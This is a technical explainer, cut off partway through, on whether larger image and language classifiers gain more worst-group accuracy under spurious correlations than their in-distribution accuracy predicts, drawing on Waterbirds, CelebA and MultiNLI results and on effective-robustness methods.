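# Do larger models gain more worst-group accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts?

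## What does worst-group accuracy measure, and what could scale change?

Image and text classifiers often pick up cues that happen to accompany the right answer in their training data. Researchers call these cues spurious features and have built benchmarks to measure how badly a classifier does when they mislead it. The usual score is worst-group accuracy (WGA), the classifier's accuracy on the kind of example it handles worst. Large pretrained networks often have higher WGA than small ones, but they are usually also more accurate on ordinary test data. It is therefore unclear whether size specifically helps with the difficult examples or just makes a network better at everything.

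### A waterbird on land

The correct label for a picture of a mallard in a bamboo forest is "waterbird". The bird is the core feature because it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature because it doesn't determine the label but is correlated with it in the training data, where most birds in forests are landbirds. In this picture, the background points to the wrong label.

Pictures like this come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built from two older collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of their original photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear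 on land.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The majority groups, where the background matches the bird, contain 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The minority groups contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every minority image wrong.

Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where the loss ℓ is large when the model gives the correct label $y_i$ of an input $x_i$ a low probability:

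$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This formula does not include groups. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the average, so a model can have high average accuracy while failing on them.

Two numbers describe the result. Write $A_g$ for a model's test accuracy on group g, and $w_g$ for that group's share of the training data. Then

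$$\text{ID accuracy} = \sum_{g} w_g A_g, \qquad \text{WGA} = \min_{g} A_g$$

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh data with the same mix of groups as the training set. On Waterbirds, this means weighting each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds of each kind evenly between the two backgrounds to have enough rare cases to measure, so a plain average over the test set would count the minority groups far too heavily. The background-only rule has an ID accuracy of 95% and a WGA of zero.

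The formulas also link worst-group accuracy and ID accuracy only weakly. If a model's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 20 points and nothing else changed, its ID accuracy would rise by about 0.23 points. So if the two accuracies do move together across many models, the cause must be something about the models, not the weighting.

A network can have a low WGA on Waterbirds because the backgrounds mislead it, not because birds such as waterbirds on land are hard to recognise. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network that most work on these benchmarks uses. They trained it on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. WGA on the ordinary test images was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When they replaced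 the test backgrounds with plain grey, all three networks reached about 94%, although that test is somewhat easier because grey images have only two groups, one per kind of bird.

WGA covers only the spurious features that someone has labelled. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls WGA the most common metric in the field, and warns that a model may come to depend on other cues while it depends less on the labelled one.

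### Six benchmarks, and two that differ in kind

Most of the evidence on scale comes from six datasets, including Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses all six and lists how many examples each group has.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature | Training examples per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | background | landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on land 56; waterbird on water 1,057 |
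| CelebA hair colour | blond or not, from photographs of celebrities | gender | non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | whether a sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral to another | negation words such as "never" | contradiction 57,498 without negation, 11,158 with; entailment 67,376 and 1,521; neutral 66,630 and 1,992 |
| CivilComments | toxic or neutral online comment | mention of a gender, race, religion or LGBT identity | neutral 148,186 without a mention, 90,337 with; toxic 12,731 and 17,784 |
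| FMoW | one of 62 types of building or land use, from satellite images | region of the world | Asia 17,809; Europe 34,816; Africa 1,582; Americas 20,973; Oceania 1,641 |
| CXR-14 | collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or not, from chest X-rays | chest drain | unknown in training; in validation 10,714 without the disease, 204 with it and no drain, 300 with it and a drain |

CelebA is similar to Waterbirds. Women make up 94% of the blond people in its training set, and the 1,387 blond men are under 1% of its 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, about three quarters of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. The link is much weaker in CivilComments, where 58% of toxic comments mention one of the listed identities, compared with 38% of neutral ones.

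WGA on CivilComments also depends on how the groups are formed. Izmailov and colleagues combine all identities into one yes-or-no feature and get four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues pair the label with each of eight identities separately and get sixteen overlapping groups. With BERT, a standard pretrained language model, WGA was 61.0% with the four groups and 55.6% with the sixteen, so the two figures should not go on the same plot.

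FMoW and CXR-14 are different in kind. Each FMoW group is a region containing all 62 labels, so WGA on FMoW is the accuracy in the worst region. The model isn't meant to ignore the region, but Africa and Oceania each supply only about 2% of the training images, so training for average accuracy gives them little weight. There is also a time shift, since the training images are from before 2016 and the test images are from 2016 or later.

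In CXR-14, the spurious feature is a chest drain, a treatment for a collapsed lung. Many patients with the condition already have a drain when the X-ray is taken, so a network can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on collapsed-lung patients without a drain, who would benefit most from a diagnosis. But Izmailov and colleagues know of no healthy patient with a drain in the data, so there is no group in which a drain would wrongly suggest a collapsed lung, and using it need not lower accuracy on the other groups.

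Accuracy would also be a poor measure for CXR-14, because 95% of the training images show no pneumothorax, so a model that always answered "no" would be highly accurate. Izmailov and colleagues instead use the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They compute one AUC for patients with a drain and one for patients without, each against the healthy group. They use the lower of the two in place of WGA, and the AUC for all patients together in place of ID accuracy.

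### Where an ordinary ResNet-50 starts

In an image classifier of this sort, a backbone turns the picture into a list of numbers (the features), and a final linear layer turns the features into a label. Almost all researchers who use Waterbirds start with a backbone already trained on a large general image collection (pretraining). They then attach a new final layer and continue training the whole network on Waterbirds (fine-tuning). ResNet-50 is usually pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

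Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM and got a WGA of 68.9% on Waterbirds and 44.0% on CelebA. They took their training settings from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose own ResNet-50 had an ID accuracy of 98.1% on Waterbirds and 95.3% on CelebA. So a network with about 95% ID accuracy on CelebA can misclassify more than half of the images in its worst group.

Reports on this one network vary a lot, however.

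| ResNet-50 trained with ERM | Waterbirds, ID / WGA (%) | CelebA, ID / WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | – / 68.9 | – / 44.0 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1 / 74.9 | 95.3 / 46.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, one pass through the data | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 |

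Every row uses the same backbone, but WGA on Waterbirds ranges from 6.7% to 74.9%. Someone comparing a small network with a large one under different training settings could easily mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of size. On Waterbirds, ID accuracy and WGA rise and fall together across the rows. On CelebA they don't, because the strong penalty gave the highest ID accuracy of the five rows but a lower WGA than the standard settings.

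The network in the standard-settings row classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of its worst group at test time. It had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

Some of the variation is noise, because WGA is measured on few images. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, Sagawa and colleagues reported a standard deviation due to test set size of 1.9 points for WGA on Waterbirds and 3.7 points on CelebA, compared with 0.2 points for average accuracy on both. A three-point difference in WGA between two CelebA models is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

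### What "scale" can mean

Networks in the same family share a design but differ in size. The ResNet family runs from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, where the number is the layer count. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, two newer designs, also range from small to huge. People who say that scale improves WGA may mean any of three different comparisons.

**Larger networks trained from scratch.** The network starts from random weights and is trained only on the benchmark. Extra depth (more layers) or width (more units in each layer) gives it more capacity, but it must still learn about waterbirds on land from the same 56 pictures. It could use the extra capacity to represent birds better or to memorise those pictures.

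**Larger pretrained networks.** ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 can both be pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the pretraining data stay fixed while the network size grows. The larger network may already have better features before any training on Waterbirds.

**More pretraining data.** The same ConvNeXt, at the same size, is available with pretraining on ImageNet-1k or on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 categories. As Izmailov and colleagues point out, many of the Waterbirds species are categories in ImageNet-22k, so a gain on this benchmark may only reflect pretraining on images of those species.

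*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) separates the first two comparisons by varying depth and width independently, each with both pretrained and random starting weights. Collections of downloaded models rarely allow this separation, because a larger model may also have been trained on more data. It is best to use "scale" only for model size and to treat the amount of pretraining data as a separate variable.

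A change in either variable could help the backbone represent the bird more clearly or lead the final layer to put less weight on the background. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from WGA alone, so some also refit only the final layer on group-balanced data, a procedure called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

### Three possible answers

Suppose a larger network reaches an ID accuracy of 98.7% and a WGA of 85% on Waterbirds (these figures are invented). That is 0.6 points more ID accuracy and ten points more WGA than the ResNet-50 of Kirichenko and colleagues. Whether size explains the extra WGA depends on what other networks with an ID accuracy of 98.7% achieve. We can check by plotting many models, with ID accuracy on one axis and WGA on the other, and seeing where the large ones fall.

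Small and large models may follow the same trend between in-distribution accuracy and worst-group accuracy. A small network that reached 98.7% in-distribution accuracy would then also have a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and size would help the worst group only by raising in-distribution accuracy. Any other improvement that raised in-distribution accuracy as much, such as a better training recipe, should help the worst group equally.

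Alternatively, large models may lie above the trend, with higher worst-group accuracy than smaller models with the same in-distribution accuracy. This surplus over the predicted value is called effective robustness, and it would mean that size helps on the difficult examples in a way that in-distribution accuracy does not capture.

There may also be no single trend. Models with the same ID accuracy may differ widely in WGA, the relation may be steep in one range and flat or even falling in another, or it may change from one dataset to the next. Whether large models beat the prediction would then depend on which models were used to fit the line.

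## How is a gain beyond in-distribution accuracy measured?

To measure whether large models gain more worst-group accuracy (WGA) than their in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts, we first need to check that the two follow a trend. The tools for finding one come from research on whether image classifiers do as well on new photographs as on those in a well-known test set.

### Test sets built a second time

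By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same few test sets for almost ten years, so published accuracies might have come partly from overfitting to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

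All models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Their ranking hardly changed, though, and a straight line summarised the relation between old and new accuracy well. For CIFAR-10 it was

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

so each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Familiarity with the old images should have produced the opposite pattern, with later models gaining less on the new images than on the old.

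The fit improved when Recht and colleagues put both accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy α with $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so the step from 95% to 97% is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%. A line on ordinary axes cannot fit the whole range, because accuracies stop at 0% and 100%. For example, the CIFAR-10 formula above gives a negative new accuracy for any model with an old accuracy under 43%.

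Recht and colleagues also offer a toy model of why a line might appear on this scale, though they stress that it isn't meant as the true explanation. Each model j has a single number, its skill $s_j$, and each image has a difficulty τ. The model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives the model's accuracy:

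$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The probit transform removes the outer Φ and leaves a linear function of skill. Two test sets give two linear functions of the same $s_j$, and eliminating $s_j$ gives a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \quad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

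A harder second test set lowers the line, and one with more varied difficulty flattens it. This holds only if a single number for skill is enough to describe each model. One number would not be enough for two networks that recognise birds equally well but rely on the background to different degrees.

### Accuracy on the line

Rebuilt test sets differ only slightly from the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger changes. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on data from the first, measured each model's accuracy on test sets from both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes. They trained over 3,000 models in all, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers.

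The table below shows some of their linear fits. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy that the line accounts for, and a value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | OOD test | R² on the probit scale | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
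| FMoW satellite images | later images, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-rendered objects | different lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularization, training time and the number of training images. All of these changes moved models along the same line (R² of 0.99). Increasing model size therefore raised accuracy on the new test set about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted.

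The FMoW result is the closest to our question because it plots worst-group accuracy, measured by region, against ID accuracy. Fine-tuned ImageNet models had higher accuracy on both measures than models trained from scratch, but they lay on the same line. So on this dataset, pretraining improved worst-region accuracy by about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Unlike Waterbirds, however, FMoW has no minority groups in which a cue points to the wrong label.

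Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the trend, such as Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models must detect tumours, and the OOD images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs still left a large spread. Camelyon17 therefore has no trend from which to measure a model's distance.

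Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images produced another exception. When the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that its pixels varied together as those of real pictures do. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during fine-tuning also affected the relation.

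A theorem in the same paper suggests why trends like these may not carry over to spurious correlations. In the theorem, each of two classes follows a spherical Gaussian distribution, and the shift rescales the distributions and moves their means in a random direction. On the probit scale, linear classifiers' accuracies before and after the shift then lie close to a straight line, and the deviations shrink as the number of dimensions grows. But the proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. Waterbirds doesn't meet this condition, because the minority groups reverse the cue that the classifier has learned to use.

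Later papers question how much the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy shows about spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that many benchmarks show this trend because their OOD data lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) finds coherent subsets of OOD test sets on which the trend fails even though it holds for the whole set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2025) finds that noisy data combined with nuisance features can even make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. A worst group is also a subset, chosen because a cue misleads there, so a good linear fit on ImageNet-V2 is little reason to assume one on Waterbirds.

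### Distance from the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, gave effective robustness its formula. For a model f with accuracy $\text{acc}_1$ on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ on the shifted one,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here β is the reference trend, the function that gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, then used it to judge models with special robustness training or extra training data. For our question, $\text{acc}_1$ is ID accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ is WGA. With a line on the probit scale, the trend is

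$$\beta(x) = \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b\right)$$

where the fit supplies a and b. To get a prediction, we convert the model's ID accuracy to the probit scale, apply the line and convert back. The subtraction then takes place in ordinary percentage points. Taori and colleagues used the logit, log(x/(1 − x)), in place of the probit; the two have similar shapes.

Measuring robustness by the drop from one test set to the other can rank models differently than measuring it by shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop, but the second has the higher shifted accuracy. Drops also shrink along any trend with a slope above 1, simply because the models get more accurate.

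Results on CIFAR-10 show that a larger model can gain more accuracy on a new test set than on the original one and still only follow the trend across models. A 110-layer ResNet had an accuracy of 93.5% on the original test set and 85.2% on the new one. A Wide ResNet had 95.9% and 89.7%, a gain of 2.4 points on the original images and 4.5 on the new ones. The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 85.3% and 89.4% for these networks on the new test set, so both have an effective robustness close to zero. Likewise, a large model that gains ten points of WGA for one point of ID accuracy has no surplus if smaller models gain at that rate too.

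Surpluses on ImageNet were usually small. Among the more accurate models, the largest surpluses belonged to networks trained on far more data than usual, such as a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (2.1 points) and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images (1.5 points). Extra data didn't guarantee a surplus, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below its predicted accuracy. Changes in architecture gave little gain beyond what standard accuracy predicted.

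A single line can also be the wrong reference. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, but above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit separate lines for models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

High effective robustness doesn't by itself make a model useful. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a good model's answers with random ones can produce it. If the Wide ResNet above guessed among the ten classes on a tenth of the images, its accuracy would fall to about 87.3% on the old test set and 81.7% on the new one. The CIFAR-10 line predicts about 74.9% on the new set for a model that scores 87.3% on the old one, so the model would have an effective robustness of nearly seven points.

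To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. In one of their tests on video frames, networks trained to withstand deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Showing that scale helps the worst group therefore requires both a rise in WGA and a positive distance from the trend.

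The size of the gain also depends on when in training it is measured. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained models it rose, peaked and then declined, although both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy kept improving. Larger models reached higher peaks, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had vanished by the end of training. Some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. If a large model is stopped early and small ones are trained to the end, the large model may show a gain that comes from the stopping point.

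### Four language models on MultiNLI

The calculation is easy to do with published numbers. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of DeBERTa, a more advanced language model, on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. They reported ID accuracy and WGA but not effective robustness, so we calculated the last two columns below ourselves.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | WGA (%) | Predicted WGA (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
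|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3 | 66.1 | used for the line | – |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9 | 80.4 | used for the line | – |
| BERT-Large | 84.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2 | 81.2 | 83.2 | −2.0 |

On the probit scale, BERT-Base has an ID accuracy of 0.927 and a WGA of 0.415, and DeBERTa-Base has 1.221 and 0.856. The reference line through these two models has a slope of 1.498 and an intercept of −0.973. BERT-Large's ID accuracy is 1.019 on this scale, so its predicted WGA is 1.498 × 1.019 − 0.973 = 0.554, which converts back to 71.0%. Its actual WGA was 70.6%.

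Both Large models had higher WGA than their Base versions, by 4.5 and 0.8 points, but both fall below the line. On these numbers, the larger models gained slightly less WGA than their gain in ID accuracy would predict.

However, a line through only two models can't show whether a deviation of two percentage points is unusual, because it passes through both models' points exactly and leaves no scatter for comparison. The two Base models also differ in design as well as accuracy, and Izmailov and colleagues gave DeBERTa longer inputs (220 tokens, or pieces of words, compared with 150). DeBERTa-Large lies outside the range that the two reference models cover, so the line's prediction for it is an extrapolation.

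Chance differences between training runs could also reverse the result. In a separate experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of three BERT runs on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If DeBERTa-Base had scored 1.1 points lower and DeBERTa-Large 1.1 points higher, DeBERTa-Large's effective robustness would be about +0.3 instead of −2.0.

### How the scatter plot can mislead

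More models would help, but a plot with dozens of points has problems of its own.

Worst groups are small, so estimates of their accuracy are noisy. CelebA's validation split contains 182 blond men. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 182}$, or about 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of more than seven points either way. The rebuilt ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, and its interval is about one point either way. A surplus of two points would therefore be detectable on ImageNet but not on a group of 182 images. Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more reliable, because they tend to fail on the same difficult images and part of the sampling error cancels.

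Taking the minimum over groups also biases WGA downward, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. In the Waterbirds validation split, each of the two groups of waterbirds has 133 images. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both and higher on the landbirds. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the lower of the two will average about 88.5%. The bias almost disappears if accuracy is far lower on one group than on the others, since the same group then comes last every time. The bias is therefore largest for models with the most similar accuracy across groups. If large models are among them, their WGA will look a little too low compared with that of small models.

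ID accuracies often lie close together, which weakens the correlation. If b is the slope of the trend, $V_x$ the variance of the models' ID accuracies and $V_e$ the variance of the scatter around the line, then

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2 V_x}{b^2 V_x + V_e}$$

Suppose r² is 0.9 across a wide range of models, so the variance explained by the trend is nine times the residual variance. If we keep only models from a range of in-distribution accuracy one third as wide, the explained variance shrinks by a factor of nine and r² falls to 0.5, even though the trend hasn't changed. A low r² on CelebA, where ordinary networks all reach about 95% in-distribution accuracy, is therefore weaker evidence against a trend than the same r² on a dataset where accuracy varies widely between models.

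A narrow range of ID accuracy also flattens the fitted slope when ID accuracy is measured with noise. Sagawa and colleagues put the noise from test set size at about 0.2 points for average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. If the true ID accuracies of the reference models have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, ordinary least squares recovers on average 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) of the true slope, or 80%. If a large model's ID accuracy really implies a ten-point gain in WGA, the fitted line predicts a gain of only eight, so the model appears to have two points of effective robustness that it doesn't have. This error favours large models, the opposite of the bias of the minimum.

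The points on the plot aren't independent. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, including five depths of ResNet and several sizes of ConvNeXt. Members of a family share a design and often a pretraining recipe, and if that recipe suits the worst group, the whole family will lie above the line. Izmailov and colleagues also note that their default training settings were poor for some vision transformers, which could lower the accuracy of related models together. Treating all 78 models as independent observations therefore gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. An analyst can resample whole families to estimate the uncertainty of the line.

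A gain in worst-group accuracy also raises ID accuracy directly, because ID accuracy includes the worst group. On Waterbirds, a 30-point gain on the rarest group adds only 0.35 points to ID accuracy, which is too little to produce a broad trend but isn't negligible when two models differ by half a point. On CivilComments, where the smallest of the four groups makes up 4.7% of the training data, the same gain would add 1.4 points.

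### What an analyst has to report

Two people can calculate different values of effective robustness from the same accuracies, so a report must state the choices used to calculate the value. Miller and colleagues recommend showing a scatter plot of relevant models and giving both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for any new method, but a claim about scale requires more detail.

The measured gain depends on which reference models are used to fit the line. Including the large models shifts the line towards them and hides some of their surplus. Using only small models avoids this but may require extrapolation. Andreassen and colleagues wanted reference models that ranged from low to high accuracy, so they added some simple, inaccurate classifiers to fill the lower end. The reference models should also have had comparable training, because the point at which training stops can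 matter a lot.

The scale of the axes matters most for the best models. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones. Its score on the new images can be predicted from a straight line through the Wide ResNet and an older network, which scored 88.5% on the old images and 77.5% on the new ones. On ordinary axes the line predicts 93.8%, which leaves a surplus of 1.7 points. On probit axes it predicts 95.0%, and the surplus shrinks to half a point, well within the measurement error. Reporting both versions would show whether a surplus depends on the scale.

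The ID test set also needs a description. On Waterbirds, a plain average over the test set would give the minority groups half the weight, and the background-only rule would score 50% instead of 95%. If that average were on the horizontal axis, much of the trend in the plot would result from how the average is computed. When the models also differ in their pretraining data, one ID test set may not be enough for a fair comparison.

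Results from several random seeds show how much of a deviation is due to chance. A study should state whether it averages the worst-group accuracy of each run, or averages each group's accuracy over the runs and then takes the lowest. The second figure is never lower than the first, and it is less biased downward by noise in the group accuracies.

Finally, the slope within each model family should be reported alongside the slope across families, because only the slope within a family describes what happens when the same design gets larger. WGA rose by about 2.0 points per point of ID accuracy from BERT-Base to BERT-Large, and by about 0.6 from DeBERTa-Base to DeBERTa-Large. Between the two Base models it rose by 2.2, but that comparison reflects a change in design, not size. The slope across a mixed collection of models can therefore be much steeper than the slope within a family.

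## Do larger models gain worst-group accuracy at all?

The best-known early study found that worst-group accuracy falls as models grow. Later work with pretrained networks mostly found that it rises, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in training.

### When a larger model does worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took the features that a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 computes from each image, multiplied them by a random matrix, set negative results to zero and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting m numbers. They varied m, the model size, from 1 to 10,000.

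Their main experiments didn't use ERM. They minimized a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{rw}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{w_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. Every group then has the same total weight, so one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land.

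With this loss, the models with the best WGA were too small to fit all their training data. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a WGA of 73.4%, while models large enough to classify every training image correctly reached 57.6% at best. Average accuracy moved the other way and improved with size on both datasets. The CelebA results show how much the training method matters:

| CelebA model | Training | Average accuracy (%) | WGA (%) |
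|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to fit all training data | reweighted | 88.7 | 74.4 |
| Large | reweighted | above 88.7 | under 40 |
| Large (width 96) | ERM | 95.4 | under 50 |
| Large | equal-sized groups, most data discarded | 88.9 | 84.9 |

In these experiments, larger ERM models gained average accuracy but almost no worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy rose with size to 95.4% on CelebA and 95.8% on Waterbirds, while worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and around 56% on Waterbirds at every size.

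In the last two rows of the table, the model with 6.5 points lower average accuracy has at least 35 points higher worst-group accuracy. A single trend line can't describe models trained in such different ways, which matters when choosing reference models.

### Memorising the rare examples

A model interpolates its training data when it classifies every training example correctly. It is overparameterized when it has more than enough parameters to do so. Many models can interpolate the same data. One might recognise the birds and memorise the training images in which the bird is hard to make out. Another might use the background and memorise the minority images, where the background is typical of the wrong class. The second model fails on new minority images.

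Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. They tested this on 3,000 simulated examples in which the label and a spurious attribute agreed 90% of the time. Each input contained 100 noisy copies of the label and 100 much cleaner copies of the spurious attribute. Small models reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models levelled off at about 45%.

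The noise variance was 100 in the label copies, so their average has a noise variance of 1 and falls on the wrong side of zero for 16% of examples. A model that used only these copies would have to memorise about 480 examples, while one that used only the spurious copies would have to memorise just the 300 minority examples. If the groups were the same size, the second figure would rise to 1,500, and using the label copies would require less memorisation. In the simulations, large models did have the best WGA when the groups were equal, and also when the spurious copies contained only noise.

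The paper proves a version of this for linear classifiers with many extra noise inputs, which the classifier can use to memorise individual examples. Among all classifiers that separate the training data, logistic regression converges to the one with the smallest weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. For suitable positive constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$ and noise variance σ²,

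$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

The first bound shows that some classifier using only the spurious feature has weights that grow with the number of minority examples, $n_{\text{min}}$. The second shows that the weights of any classifier using only the core feature grow with the size of the whole training set, n. When minority examples are rare enough, the spurious classifier therefore has smaller weights. The resulting theorem caps WGA at one third for large models, but it assumes that the majority groups make up at least 99.95% of the data, compared with 95% on Waterbirds.

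The linear analysis also explains why reweighting stops helping. Once a classifier can separate the training data, the solution with the smallest weights is the same however much each example counts in the loss. Reweighted training and ERM therefore converge to the same classifier. This fits the Waterbirds results, where large reweighted models reached 57.6% at best and ERM models about 56%. Extra size seems to have removed the benefit of reweighting rather than made ERM worse.

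When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest one, larger models had higher average accuracy and higher WGA on both datasets. The smaller groups left only 224 training images on Waterbirds. A strong penalty on large weights also helped large reweighted models. With that penalty, WGA appeared to rise with size on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the best model was still a small one.

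Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, changed the loss in a way that still affects the model after it interpolates the training data. They multiplied the model's output by a different factor for each group, which forces the model to classify some groups with a larger margin than others. This raised WGA even for larger models, and they concluded that this result refuted the 2020 hypothesis. The result shows that a large model need not have a low WGA, but not that size was harmless under the original reweighted loss.

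### Ordinary fine-tuning at different sizes

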